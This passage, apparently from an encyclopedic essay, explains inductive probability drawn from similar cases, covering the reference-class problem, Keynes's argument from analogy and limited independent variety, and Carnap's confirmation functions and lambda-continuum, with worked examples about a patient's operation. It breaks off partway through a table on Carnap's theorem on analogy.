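# Inductive Probability from Similarity: Keynes, Carnap and Their Successors

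## The problem of inferring a probability from similar cases

Inductive probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Much of the evidence people rely on concerns cases that resemble the one in question without matching it. For about a century, philosophers, statisticians and economists have looked for rules for deriving a probability from such resemblances. The economist John Maynard Keynes analysed this reasoning in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) under its old name, the argument from analogy. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked from the 1940s until his death in 1970 on formal systems for calculating how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Later writers amended his systems, largely because they took so little account of resemblance. Other writers start from recorded frequencies, or from events whose probability is already settled.

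Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, describe a woman, Mary, who must decide whether to have an operation. It should improve her quality of life, but it carries serious risks, so she asks her physician how probable the various outcomes are. The physician has records of other patients, but they differ from Mary in age, sex, weight and blood pressure, and different surgeons operated on them in different hospitals. No two cases are identical, so the choice of which records to count affects the probability she is given.

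Suppose the operation succeeded for 180 of 200 past patients, for 32 of the 40 who were women over sixty, and for 3 of the 5 who were women over sixty with high blood pressure. Mary fits all three descriptions, so her probability of success is 90, 80 or 60 per cent, depending on which group the physician uses. If the physician also matches patients by weight and surgeon, there may be no records left. A reference class is a group that contains the new case and in which the frequency of the outcome is known, and Mary belongs to many. In *Frequentism Revisited*, Gilboa's (2009) physician tells the patient that if they insist on measuring everything, the patient is unique in human history and nobody has yet collected any data. Hájek (2023) points out in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* that it is unclear which evidence is relevant until one appeals to probabilities. Choosing the class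 picked out by all the relevant evidence therefore requires probabilities, which are what Mary wanted to find.

In practice, physicians ignore differences between patients that have no causal bearing on the operation. Hesse, in *Analogy and Confirmation Theory*, objects that this cannot be where the justification ends. To call a difference causally irrelevant is to accept a causal law, and people accept causal laws on the basis of instances that also differed from one another in ways somebody decided to overlook. The many good predictions made by overlooking differences don't solve the problem, since those occasions were not identical either. The same problem arises with parked cars and coin tosses, as no two are exactly alike. For Gilboa and colleagues, the coin and the operation differ only in degree, and anyone who counts tosses has already judged them similar enough to count together.

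Mary's operation is the target case, the one whose probability somebody seeks. A reference case is one with an outcome or a probability already known, with which the target case is compared. (In the literature on analogy, for instance in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), it usually goes by the name of "source".)

### Three readings of probability

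Mary's question can mean at least three things. On the evidential reading, which defines inductive probability, she is asking how strongly the records, together with what the physician knows about her, support the hypothesis that the operation will succeed. Carnap wrote c(h, e) for the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h, and a confirmation function is a function that gives these values. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) explains a value of 3/5 through betting: a person who has this evidence and no other relevant knowledge would be unreasonable to bet on h at odds higher than 3 to 2. Two physicians with different records may therefore reach different values for the same patient without either making a mistake.

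She may instead be asking about a frequency, the share of successes in a long run of operations of a specified type. That share is a fact about the world, like the fraction of Americans who have blood group A. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, uses a coin that has either two heads or two tails to distinguish the evidential reading from what he calls physical probability. The physical probability of heads is 0 or 1, depending on the coin, and a long series of tosses would show which. For someone who knows only that the coin is one of these two kinds, the inductive probability of heads is plausibly 1/2, whichever kind it is.

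On the third reading, a probability is a particular person's degree of belief. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this view. It requires a person's degrees of belief to follow the laws of probability, but it allows two people with the same evidence to disagree.

Keynes and Carnap both worked with the evidential reading, though Keynes thought that probabilities had numerical values only in special situations such as games of chance. Carnap considered frequencies equally legitimate and thought the long quarrel between the two schools was futile because their theories were about different concepts. His later systems admitted more and more confirmation functions, which brought him nearer to the personal reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* still warns against equating his functions with anyone's actual beliefs, because they describe where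 a reasonable person would start before taking account of the evidence. De Finetti's followers, including several who added similarity to Carnap's rules, treat the starting point itself as a personal judgement. Gilboa and colleagues extend the frequency tradition by giving more weight to more similar cases. They call the result "objective", meaning that most reasonable people would agree on it.

### A small language for describing cases

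Comparing Mary with earlier patients requires a fixed vocabulary, such as three yes-or-no properties: being over sixty, having high blood pressure, and having a successful operation. A complete description states whether a patient has each property, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible descriptions, and every individual fits exactly one. Carnap calls these descriptions Q-predicates in *On Inductive Logic*. A language with p yes-or-no properties has 2^p of them.

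| Q-predicate | Over sixty | High blood pressure | Operation succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Q2 | yes | yes | no |
| Q3 | yes | no | yes |
| Q4 | yes | no | no |
| Q5 | no | yes | yes |
| Q6 | no | yes | no |
| Q7 | no | no | yes |
| Q8 | no | no | no |

Mary is over sixty and has high blood pressure, so she will be a Q1 if she comes through the operation well and a Q2 if she doesn't. Suppose the records hold a single patient, a Q3, who was over sixty, had normal blood pressure and came through well. Q3 shares two of its three properties with Q1, but only age with Q2. If similarity matters, the record should therefore make Q1 more probable than Q2. It is harder to say how much more probable, and Hesse proved that on Carnap's earlier confirmation functions the record makes no difference to which is more probable.

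The vocabulary also limits which differences can be described. The table omits Mary's weight and her surgeon, so this language cannot distinguish two patients who differ only in weight or surgeon.

Many properties have more than two values. A family is a set of attributes of one kind, such as colours or shapes, and each individual has exactly one attribute from the set. A yes-or-no property and its negation form a family of two. If the physician sorts blood pressure into low, normal and high, the number of complete descriptions rises from eight to 2 × 3 × 2 = 12.

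The remaining two definitions concern series of observations. Carnap imagined drawing four balls, each black or white, from an urn. The first three are black, white and black. A predictive probability is the probability of the next observation given the earlier ones, in this case the probability that the fourth ball is black. Calculating it requires a probability for each complete series of four. Only two series begin with the three colours observed. On the method Carnap favoured, black-white-black-black has probability 3/60 and black-white-black-white has 2/60, so the predictive probability of black is 3/60 divided by their sum, 5/60, which is 3/5.

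Carnap's probabilities are exchangeable, which means that the probability of a series does not depend on its order. For example, each of the four series with three black balls and one white has probability 3/60. In symbols, the probability that X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂, and so on up to Xₙ = xₙ stays the same however one rearranges the values x₁ to xₙ, so it depends only on how often each value occurs. Exchangeability alone does not determine the predictive probabilities. If all sixteen possible series have probability 1/16, order is again irrelevant, but the predictive probability of black is 1/2 no matter which colours came before, and a person who reasoned this way would learn nothing from the draws.

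Exchangeability can also be the wrong assumption. For a surgeon who is still learning an operation, two failures followed by two successes is more likely than the reverse. Whether one may then drop the assumption depends on how one interprets probability. Carnap defended it as a requirement of logic, which should not discriminate between individuals except on the basis of what the evidence and the hypothesis say about them. According to Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, de Finetti considered it a personal judgement about the structure of a particular learning situation, and one that requires knowledge. On de Finetti's view, a person who finds exchangeability unsuitable is free to adopt a different assumption.

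Neither of them meant that exchangeable patients are alike. If the records list a Q3 followed by a Q8, exchangeability means that the opposite order would have been just as probable. It does not determine how much weight the Q3, who shares Mary's age group, should have in Mary's case compared with the Q8.

### Individuals, attributes and kinds

So far the similarities have been between individuals. Two patients share some properties and differ in others, and a theory needs a way to weigh the agreements against the differences. In earlier work that Huttegger discusses, Maher built a system on this basis for two yes-or-no properties, in which two Q-predicates count as similar when they share one of the underlying properties.

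Attributes can also be similar to each other. Orange is closer to red than blue is, so someone who has just drawn an orange ball might reasonably expect red next time a little more than someone who has drawn a blue one. In a language that contains only colours, an orange ball and a red ball have nothing in common, so the similarity is between the colours themselves. Maher states the general expectation that if attribute F1 is more similar to F2 than to F3, finding an F2 should raise the probability of F1 more than finding an F3 would. One of Carnap's axioms rules this out, which Carnap accepted so long as such differences in similarity were insignificant. He later added geometrical spaces of qualities, in which attributes lie at measurable distances from each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms used a wheel of fortune, where a stop at one position should make neighbouring positions more probable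 too. If the possible outcomes in Mary's case were full recovery, partial recovery and death, a record of partial recovery could lend some support to full recovery.

In the remaining group, the similar cases are kinds of thing. Osmium, platinum and rhodium are metals that share significant chemical properties, so tests showing that osmium and rhodium conduct electricity seem relevant to whether platinum does. The attribute, conducting electricity, stays the same while the kind of thing varies. Similarly, in 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds whose chemical structure resembled morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on animals and then on people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

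Whether something counts as a kind or an individual depends partly on the model. Hesse treats platinum and rhodium as two individuals, each with a list of properties, and wants evidence from platinum to support a prediction about rhodium better than evidence from a dissimilar substance such as oxygen does. Huttegger uses much the same metals but treats each as a type that can be tested many times. His system keeps a separate tally of outcomes for each type, and a fixed parameter determines how far the tally for one type counts towards predictions about another. This parameter reflects a prior judgement about the types and doesn't require anyone to specify what they have in common, whereas Hesse has to derive the strength of the analogy from the listed properties. A system can therefore handle one sort of resemblance but not another. For example, Skyrms's wheel can't be used to make predictions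 about a patient who shares Mary's age but not her blood pressure.

### Known outcomes and known probabilities

A reference case can serve two purposes. One is to provide evidence. If an earlier patient's operation succeeded, for example, it counts in full or in part as one more success, and if it failed, as one more failure. Most systems that descend from Carnap's use reference cases this way, as do methods that weight frequencies by similarity.

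For other reference cases, we know a probability. If 70 of the 100 balls in an urn are black, the probability that the next ball drawn will be black is 0.7. Carnap called this inference from a population to a sample "direct inference". When a fraction r of the population has a property, and the evidence contains nothing further about a particular member, the probability that this member has the property is r. This result holds for every confirmation function that treats individuals alike, so people who disagree about how to predict from a sample can still agree about the urn. Maher gives a counterpart for physical probability. Given that a type of experiment has physical probability r of a certain outcome, and that a particular trial is of that type, the inductive probability of the outcome on that trial is r.

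A probability this firm can serve as a standard of comparison. Mary's physician might ask whether a successful operation is more or less probable than drawing a black ball from the urn, and then imagine changing the number of black balls until neither event seems more probable. The urn does not have to resemble an operation, because it is used only to supply a number.

The problem is harder when the known probability belongs to something that resembles the target case. Suppose a large registry shows that the operation succeeds for 90 per cent of women under sixty. Mary is sixty-three, so she is outside that population and direct inference does not apply to her. She may be so like its members that a figure close to 90 per cent looks right, but the registry's frequency alone does not determine how close it should be, or whether it should be higher or lower.

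## Keynes's argument from analogy

David Hume observed that nothing is as alike as eggs, yet nobody expects them all to taste the same until many trials have given the same result. He could not find the reasoning that draws a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from one, if the hundred differ in no way from the one. Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, replies that there is no such reasoning and that Hume had described a poor experiment. Keynes argues that Hume should have varied the conditions, trying eggs in town and in the country, in January and in June, and might then have found that some eggs are bad however good they look.

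Our confidence that the next egg will taste like the earlier ones comes partly from how alike the eggs are and partly from how many we have eaten. Keynes calls reasoning from likeness "analogy" and reasoning from number "pure induction". He thinks that analogy provides most of the support for an inductive conclusion, and that pure induction can seldom provide any without it.

### Why the instances should differ

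Keynes analyses generalisations of the form "everything with property φ also has property f". Suppose a physician wants to know whether all women over sixty survive a certain operation. Here φ is being a woman over sixty, and f is surviving the operation. The records list three such women, all of whom survived. All three also had normal blood pressure and the same surgeon, but only two smoked. The positive analogy between them is everything they have in common, which includes their blood pressure and surgeon as well as φ and f. The negative analogy is everything true of some and false of others, such as smoking. Keynes distinguishes the known analogy from the total analogy because the women will also agree and differ in many ways that nobody has recorded.

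The shared blood pressure and the shared surgeon weaken the argument because the generalisation ignores them, yet success may depend on them. If the surgery succeeds for a fourth woman who has high blood pressure, the physician can stop worrying that success requires normal blood pressure. Another success with normal blood pressure and the same surgeon would remove neither doubt. On Keynes's view, a single instance that removes many superfluous resemblances can therefore add more to the argument than a large number that remove few.

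The number of instances still matters when knowledge is limited, because each additional patient, for example, may differ from the earlier ones in something nobody measured. Keynes regards relying on number as a last resort in an advanced science. Observers verify the predictions of the *Nautical Almanack* thousands of times a day, but he thinks Newton's theory gains more from the variety of circumstances in which they come true than from the number of verifications.

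A generalisation is also more probable at the outset if its condition φ is detailed and its conclusion f asserts little. "All women over sixty come through" follows from "all patients come through", so it is at least as probable. Hume's case would have been weaker if he had expected all eggs to be equally nourishing as well as equally tasty.

The strength of an argument from analogy does not depend on whether its generalisation is true. Keynes borrows an example from the logician William Stanley Jevons. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are divisible by five. The numbers 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are prime. The pattern in the first list holds for every number ending in five, but the pattern in the second fails for 27, which is not prime. The lists still support the two generalisations equally well, provided that they are equally good as analogies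 and the generalisations are equal in scope.

For a target case such as Mary's, the reference cases must share φ with her and should otherwise differ from one another as much as possible. But Mary has high blood pressure, and the three women in the reference cases have normal blood pressure. If the physician adds high blood pressure to φ, the three women still have f but no longer satisfy all of φ. In a footnote, Keynes is inclined to disregard such instances, though he admits that the question is "a little perplexing". The physician can still use the broader generalisation about women over sixty, but normal blood pressure is then a superfluous resemblance among the reference cases, and Mary lacks it. In Keynes's theory this weakens the argument, but there is no rule for how much it should lower the probability that Mary has f.

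### Pure induction

To work out the effect of repetition alone, let p₀ be the probability of the generalisation before anyone has examined an instance. If the generalisation is true, every instance must conform to it, so n conforming instances in a row have probability 1. If it is false, let x be the probability that an instance still conforms, given that the earlier ones did, and suppose for simplicity that x is the same each time. The probability of n conforming instances in a row is then xⁿ.

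A run of n conforming instances can come about in two ways. The probability that the generalisation is true and the run occurs is p₀ × 1. The probability that the generalisation is false and the run occurs anyway is (1 − p₀)xⁿ. After the run, the posterior probability of the generalisation, meaning its probability given this evidence, is the share of the total that belongs to the true generalisation:

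pₙ = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀)xⁿ)

If p₀ = 0.1, x = 0.5 and n = 5, then xⁿ is 0.03125, and multiplying by 0.9 gives about 0.028. The posterior is 0.1 divided by 0.128, or about 0.78. If p₀ is 0, the numerator is 0 for every n, so no amount of evidence can raise the generalisation's probability above 0.

Keynes's own derivation lets x change from one instance to the next. Suppose later instances repeat the first so exactly that anyone who knew the first could infer them. Then x is 0.5 for the first instance and 1 for all the others, and the posterior stops rising after the first instance.

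| Conforming instances | Varied instances, x = 0.5 each time | One instance and exact repeats of it | p₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0 |

The exact repeats are Hume's hundred eggs, which differ in no way from one egg. But Keynes drew the stronger conclusion that new instances are valuable only because they may add to the negative analogy. Georg Henrik von Wright had tried to refute this conclusion in earlier work, although in *A Treatise on Induction and Probability* (1951) he names Keynes as the author from whom he had learnt most. C. D. Broad, in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)* (1944), discussed the refutation only briefly because he had never seen any force in Keynes's argument. For a new instance to be valuable, the mathematics requires only that the earlier instances leave it uncertain.

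Keynes's view is plausible if the same total cause always has the same effect. An instance that matched an earlier one in every relevant respect would then have to turn out the same way, so any doubt about its outcome would be doubt about some hidden difference. This defence fails if some outcomes depend on irreducible chance. Two radium atoms may be alike in every respect even though one decays today and the other doesn't, so observing a second atom can be informative even if it is exactly like the first.

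### Limited independent variety

Pure induction requires that the initial probability p₀ exceed some definite positive number and that, if the generalisation is false, the probability that the next instance conforms stay below 1 by some definite amount. It cannot establish either condition itself. Keynes's example is the claim that the sun will rise every morning for the next million years. Past sunrises strengthen this claim only if there are other grounds for assigning a positive probability both to the claim and, if the claim is false, to the sun's failing to rise tomorrow. Jevons had assumed that an unexamined hypothesis is as likely to be true as not, which Keynes rejects as unjustifiable.

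The uniformity of nature does not by itself justify inference from similar cases. It allows a prediction when the same total cause recurs, but complete states of the universe may never recur. Broad (1920) added that nature's variety is just as marked as its uniformity and can be observed directly. Nature could be perfectly uniform while every arrangement of things, however slightly it differed from the others, obeyed its own law. Keynes points out that nobody in such a world could learn anything from similar cases.

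He therefore proposes the principle of limited independent variety, which limits the number of ways things can differ. On this view, an object's innumerable properties all arise from a finite number of underlying ones, which Keynes calls generators. Each property arises from one generator or from several in combination, and properties with the same origin form a group. Three generators allow seven groups: one for each generator, one for each pair, and one for all three together.

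In Schaumann's work, morphine both gives mice an S-shaped tail and relieves pain. If there are only seven groups, there is some chance that both effects belong to the same one, in which case a drug that produces the first will also produce the second. If the groups are equally probable, this chance is at least 1/7, which can serve as p₀. The theory also explains why a closer resemblance makes the argument stronger. The more properties φ includes, the more generators it is likely to involve, and the more likely it is that the generators of f are among them.

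According to *The Structure of Physical Individuals*, a chapter of *Nature and Necessity*, the philosopher Jean Nicod noticed that the number of basic properties, or generators, must be below a given bound and not just finite, which Keynes had missed. Ten generators allow 1,023 groups, so the chance that two properties share a group may be as low as 1/1,023. If the number of generators is finite but has no given bound, that chance could be arbitrarily small, whereas p₀ must exceed a definite figure.

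Keynes can reply that his principle needs only some positive probability of being true. If there is one chance in a hundred that there are at most ten generators, then p₀ is at least 1/102,300, and twenty varied instances with x = 0.5 raise it to about 0.91. A tiny initial probability is therefore no great obstacle. But Keynes must still answer Nicod's point by naming a bound and finding a reason to give it any positive probability.

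Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, had independently arrived at much the same principle, and thought that scientific reasoning does rely on an assumption of this kind. He doubted that generators add anything to it. It would be enough to assume that perceptible qualities tend to occur in bundles, and the generators look like a hypothetical explanation of the bundles. Keynes could concede this with little loss, since he himself restates the principle, without mentioning generators, as the claim that characteristics cohere in a finite number of groups.

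Broad's complaint about irrelevance is harder to meet. Keynes thinks we can judge directly that mere position in time and space makes no difference. Without that judgement, the fact that every observed instance lies in the past would count against any prediction. Broad calls the principle a "pious platitude", since things that differ in date or place always have different neighbours too, and one cannot assume that these are irrelevant. Keynes can answer that a generalisation which holds in one place and fails in another has left out some condition, presumably to do with the surroundings. But somebody then has to decide which surroundings matter, and Hesse's objection to the physician's causal judgements applies to that decision as well.

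Von Wright's main objection concerns the other requirement, that a false generalisation should leave the next instance uncertain by some definite amount. Broad illustrates it with counters in a bag. Suppose a bag holds a million counters, all but one of them white. If somebody draws a million times, putting the counter back after each draw, the probability that every draw is white is about 0.37. So if the hypothesis that all the counters are white starts with probability p₀ = 0.1, a million white draws raise its probability only to about 0.23. Further draws from a bag of this size would eventually settle the matter. But if the bag may be of any size, exceptions may be as rare as one likes, and no fixed number of draws is enough.

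Limited variety does not clearly exclude such exceptions, since it limits the number of groups but not how rare a group can be. A better reply is to give up the universal claim. Whichever bag it is, the probability that the next counter is white is at least 0.999999, and Broad himself argues that after a long run of white counters, another is highly probable on either hypothesis. Keynes had already considered a similar retreat for a different reason, which is that the same property can have more than one cause. Chest pain, for example, may come from two diseases, only one of which responds to a certain drug, so "everyone with chest pain responds" may be false although most patients do respond. Keynes knew of no ground for excluding such cases, and suggested that perhaps we should conclude only that any given φ is probably f. This weaker conclusion is enough for Mary, who asked about only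 one operation.

Keynes also needs to explain how anyone could know that the principle of limited variety has a positive probability. If it has one, experience can raise it, because a world with few generators should show a good deal of repetition, and ours does. Broad did not think this reasoning was circular, but he found it a mystery how we know the initial probability. Keynes held that we perceive something of the kind directly once we understand the nature of our experience, though he did not claim to have given a "perfectly adequate reason" for the theory. He also claimed to perceive directly the logical relations between evidence and hypothesis. Frank Ramsey, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction*, replied that he did not perceive them and wanted an argument that they existed. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, examines five later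 philosophers who adopted Keynes's view of probability as a relation between statements, and finds that none has obviously improved on his treatment of initial probabilities.

### Probabilities without numbers

Keynes would not have put figures such as 0.1 and 0.5 on most generalisations, because he thought that an exact number requires a division into exclusive and equally probable alternatives. Pure induction doesn't need exact figures, because p₀ only has to be greater than some number, and a probability can be greater than a number without having a numerical value itself. Peden sees this as an advantage when evidence is weak. After one favourable instance the observed frequency is 100 per cent, but Keynes can simply say that the probability is above zero.

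Keynes also denies that all probabilities can be ranked. He considers three sets of experiments, each supporting a different generalisation. One set is the largest, another varies the conditions most carefully, and the third supports the broadest generalisation. He thinks the question of which generalisation is most probable has no answer. He treats everyday evidence the same way. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor equally likely, and he recommends deciding on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

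A 1911 court case shows how people still arrive at a number. The *Daily Express* ran a beauty contest that drew 6,000 photographs. Readers would vote for fifty finalists, and Seymour Hicks would choose twelve winners from among them. One finalist sued because she had not had a reasonable opportunity to keep her appointment with him. The defence argued that her chance should be valued as it stood at the start, when she was one of 6,000 entrants. A judge in the Court of Appeal treated her as one of fifty, which gave her a chance of about one in four. But she had also come top of her district, and her chance depended on Hicks's taste. Given all this evidence, Keynes says, her chance had no numerical value, and the court could apply an average only by ignoring part of what it knew. Mary's physician likewise ignores part of the evidence when choosing a reference class.

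Keynes thinks similarity is the closest parallel to probability. A book bound in blue morocco (a goatskin leather) and a book bound in red calf are both more like a book bound in red morocco than one bound in blue calf is, since the first shares its leather and the second its colour. But their degrees of similarity to the red morocco book may not be comparable with each other. Likewise, certain marks in a painting may make it more probable that a particular artist painted it, although nobody can say they make it two or three times as probable.

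A similarity function assigns a number to each pair of books, so it can always rank the pairs, but the ranking depends on the weight given to each feature. If leather counts for 0.6 and colour for 0.4, a book in blue morocco is closer to one in red morocco than a book in red calf is. If the weights are reversed, the red calf is closer. Both choices are consistent with everything Keynes says about the bindings, which is a problem for anyone who wants to fix a probability by likeness. The same problem arises with Mary's records when one patient shares her age but not her blood pressure, and another shares her blood pressure but not her age. Likeness alone ranks two reference cases when one shares with the target case everything that the other does, and something more.

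A defender of numerical similarity can reply that the purpose of a comparison often determines how much weight each property gets. For example, leather matters much more than colour for predicting how well a binding will wear. This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing what makes leather wear out, which we can't learn just by comparing the books.

Keynes did not believe that observed frequencies could simply be turned into numerical probabilities. Pietsch explains in *A causal approach to analogy* that, on Keynes's view, there is usually no reason to give instances equal weight, because their circumstances differ. Without frequencies, one would have to weigh the agreements against the differences, which raises what Pietsch calls the counting problem of whether, for example, "blue morocco" is one property or two. Carnap later built systems that do produce numerical probabilities, and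 Hesse, in her account of models, turned to the relations among the properties within each case.

Keynes thinks that likeness can still narrow down a probability that has no number. He observes that people often judge an argument of this kind by comparing it with two imaginary ones that do have numerical probabilities and rest on much the same kind of evidence. Suppose that the physician has, besides the registry's 90 per cent for women under sixty, a figure of 70 per cent for women over seventy. The physician may reasonably judge that the probability for Mary, at sixty-three, lies between the two. Keynes thinks it is a mistake to conclude from this that there must be an exact figure in between, even one that we don't know how to find.

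## Carnap's measures of confirmation and the weight they give to a similar case

Keynes left Mary's physician with a probability somewhere between 70 and 90 per cent, and held that there was no exact figure to find. Carnap's early system gives an exact figure for every hypothesis and every piece of evidence that a chosen language can express. The figure for hypothesis h on evidence e, written c(h, e), is the share, by weight, of the possibilities left open by e in which h is true. If h is true in all of them, e entails h and the value is 1. Kaneko (2012), in *Carnap's Thought on Inductive Logic*, complains that most researchers forgot this basic idea once Carnap had published a simpler formula in 1952. Calculating c(h, e) requires first deciding how much weight each possibility should have.

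### Weighing the possibilities

Suppose there are three patients, A, B and C, and the language has a single property, whether the operation succeeds. A state-description is a complete account of which patients have which properties, such as "A and B succeed, C fails". A structure-description gives only the numbers, such as "two succeed, one fails". There are eight state-descriptions and four structure-descriptions, and each structure-description covers all the state-descriptions that differ only in which patient is which.

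| Structure-description | State-descriptions, in the order A, B, C | Weight of each if all eight are equal | Weight of each under m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes | SSS | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two successes, one failure | SSF, SFS, FSS | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| One success, two failures | SFF, FSF, FFS | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| Three failures | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Giving all eight state-descriptions the same weight, though it seems natural, would prevent anyone from learning from experience, as with the sixteen equally probable series of balls. After A and B have succeeded, SSS and SSF still have equal weight, so C's probability of success stays at 1/2. Carnap believed that Ludwig Wittgenstein had intended this measure in the *Tractatus*, and rejected it because it prevents such learning.

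His own measure, m*, gives equal weight to the structure-descriptions instead, and divides each one's weight equally among the state-descriptions it covers. The confirmation function c* follows by division:

c*(h, e) = m*(e and h) / m*(e)

After two successes, SSS has weight 1/4 and SSF has 1/12, so C's probability of success is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4. After one success it is 2/3, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* works out for the same small language. The figures for the urn in the first section also come from m*. Four balls of two colours have five structure-descriptions, each with weight 12/60. Three black balls and one white can come in four orders, each with weight 3/60, and two of each colour can come in six orders, each with weight 2/60.

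In general, if a language has k Q-predicates and a state-description assigns the first of them to N₁ individuals, the second to N₂, and so on up to a total of N, then

m* = N₁! × N₂! × … × Nₖ! × (k − 1)! / (N + k − 1)!

People who use m* learn from experience because it gives more weight to a uniform arrangement than to a mixed one. Only one arrangement has all three patients succeeding, so SSS keeps its whole quarter, while SSF shares its quarter with two others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap presented this bias as a purely logical replacement for the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. Keynes had looked for a reason to believe that the world has limited variety. Carnap needs no belief about the world, but he needs a reason to prefer m* to the many other measures that would also allow learning.

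Carnap found the grounds for treating all individuals alike compelling. He admitted that he had no comparable argument for giving structure-descriptions equal weight, since they plainly differ in their logical features. He thought only the consequences could justify the choice, so if c* handles similar cases badly, that counts directly against it. In 1950 he hoped that c* was better than earlier methods and allowed that still better ones might replace it.

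In an infinite universe, c* gives every universal law a probability of 0, however much evidence there is. The probability is also tiny in a large finite universe. With one property and a million objects, a hundred conforming cases give the law a probability of 101/1,000,001, or about 0.0001. Carnap defended this result by arguing that an engineer who calls a law reliable is betting only on the bridge under construction, not on billions of instances. In this example, the probability that the next object conforms is 101/102, or about 0.99. Carnap can therefore reason directly from past cases to the next one, without the initial probability p₀ that Keynes's generalisations required.

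### From c* to the λ-continuum

Carnap calls the number of Q-predicates that a property covers its width. Among the eight Q-predicates for age, blood pressure and outcome, being over sixty has width 4, and being over sixty with high blood pressure has width 2. If s₁ of s observed individuals have a property of width w₁, the probability on c* that the next one has it is

(s₁ + w₁) / (s + k)

Carnap's formula equals w₁/k before any observations and approaches the observed frequency s₁/s as the sample grows. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had used (s₁ + 1)/(s + 2) for any property. If there are four possible colours, his rule gives each a probability of 1/2 before the first draw, and these add up to 2. Carnap's formula gives each colour 1/4.

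In 1952 Carnap generalised the rule. Suppose a family has k attributes, and attribute i has turned up nᵢ times in n observations. The probability that the next individual has attribute i is then

(nᵢ + λ/k) / (n + λ)

The parameter λ is a positive number that acts like a number of imaginary earlier observations, spread evenly over the attributes. When λ equals k, the rule agrees with c*. The whole range of rules is called the λ-continuum. Suppose balls come in orange, red, blue and green, and the first four draws are all orange.

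| λ | Next ball orange | Next ball red | Next ball blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 40 | 0.318 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| approaching infinity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At one extreme, the predictive probability is the observed frequency. Carnap thought this hardly acceptable, because three successes in three trials would make success on the fourth certain. At the other extreme, the measure gives every state-description equal weight, and past observations do not change the prediction. Logic does not seem to determine which value in between to use, and critics have used this against the claim that Carnap's probabilities are logical. In 1952 he compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange if it proves unsatisfactory, though he later preferred to choose a method on theoretical grounds.

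His last system also allows the attributes to start with unequal weights. In Huttegger's notation, attribute i has its own prior weight αᵢ, and the rule becomes

(nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + the sum of all the α's)

If every α is 1, this is the rule of 1950, and if every α is λ/k, it is the rule of 1952.

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had developed a similar approach more than two decades before Carnap. It rests on what is now called Johnson's sufficientness postulate, which makes the predictive probability of attribute i depend only on nᵢ and n, not on how the other observations were distributed. Huttegger explains that anyone who accepts this postulate and exchangeability, and gives every finite series positive probability, must either use the rule with the α's or treat the trials as independent and learn nothing from them. Johnson's proof had gaps, which Sandy Zabell later closed. The postulate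 adds nothing when there are only two attributes, because n and n₁ already determine n₂, so Paris, a mathematician, states the result for languages with at least two yes-or-no properties, which have at least four Q-predicates.

### Four orange balls

With λ = 4, the four orange balls reduce the probabilities of red and blue from 1/4 to 1/8 each. Someone who thinks orange is closer to red than to blue would expect red to be more probable than blue. The 1952 rule makes them equally probable because it treats all the colours alike and all the balls observed are orange.

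Unequal prior weights break the tie but don't solve the problem. Suppose red has a weight of 1.5, blue 0.5, and orange and green 1 each. Red then starts with a probability of 0.375 and blue with 0.125. After four orange balls, these fall to 0.1875 and 0.0625. Red is still three times as probable as blue, as it was before the draws, so the orange balls have not favoured red over blue. Huttegger regards the sufficientness postulate as the biggest obstacle to analogy in Carnap's system because, as long as it holds, observations of one attribute cannot favour a similar attribute over a dissimilar one.

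The postulate is still reasonable for some problems. If an urn contains tickets with the names of strangers, drawing one name gives no reason to favour any particular other name. On de Finetti's view of such assumptions, a person should use Carnap's rule if they judge that the counts of other attributes are irrelevant. Someone who thinks that orange balls are relevant to red ones needs a different rule, and can see which assumption to drop because the assumptions are explicit.

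### What one similar patient adds

Carnap did better with similarities between individuals. With the eight Q-predicates and two patients, one the reference case and the other the target, there are 36 structure-descriptions, each with weight 1/36. In eight of them both patients have the same Q-predicate, and in the other 28 they have different ones. Two different Q-predicates can go to the two patients in two ways, so each state-description in which the patients differ has a weight of only 1/72.

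Suppose the reference patient is a Q1, someone over sixty with high blood pressure and a successful operation. The target is now twice as likely to be a Q1 as to satisfy any other given Q-predicate, with a probability of 2/9 for Q1 and 1/9 for each of the other seven.

Carnap's theorem on analogy follows by counting shares. Let M1 be everything known about the target, and let M2 be a narrower property, which consists of M1 and something more. Their widths are w₁ and w₂. Before anyone looks at the reference case, each Q-predicate has one share, so the probability that the target has M2 is w₂/w₁. Now suppose the reference case has M2. Whichever Q-predicate it has, that Q-predicate gains one share. Since it lies inside M2, and therefore inside M1 as well, both totals rise by one:

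(w₂ + 1) / (w₁ + 1)

Because w₂ is smaller than w₁, the new fraction is always larger than the old one. In the table below, M2 is whatever the two patients are known to share, plus a successful operation.

| Known to be true of both patients | w₂ | w₁ | Probability of success before | Probability of success after |
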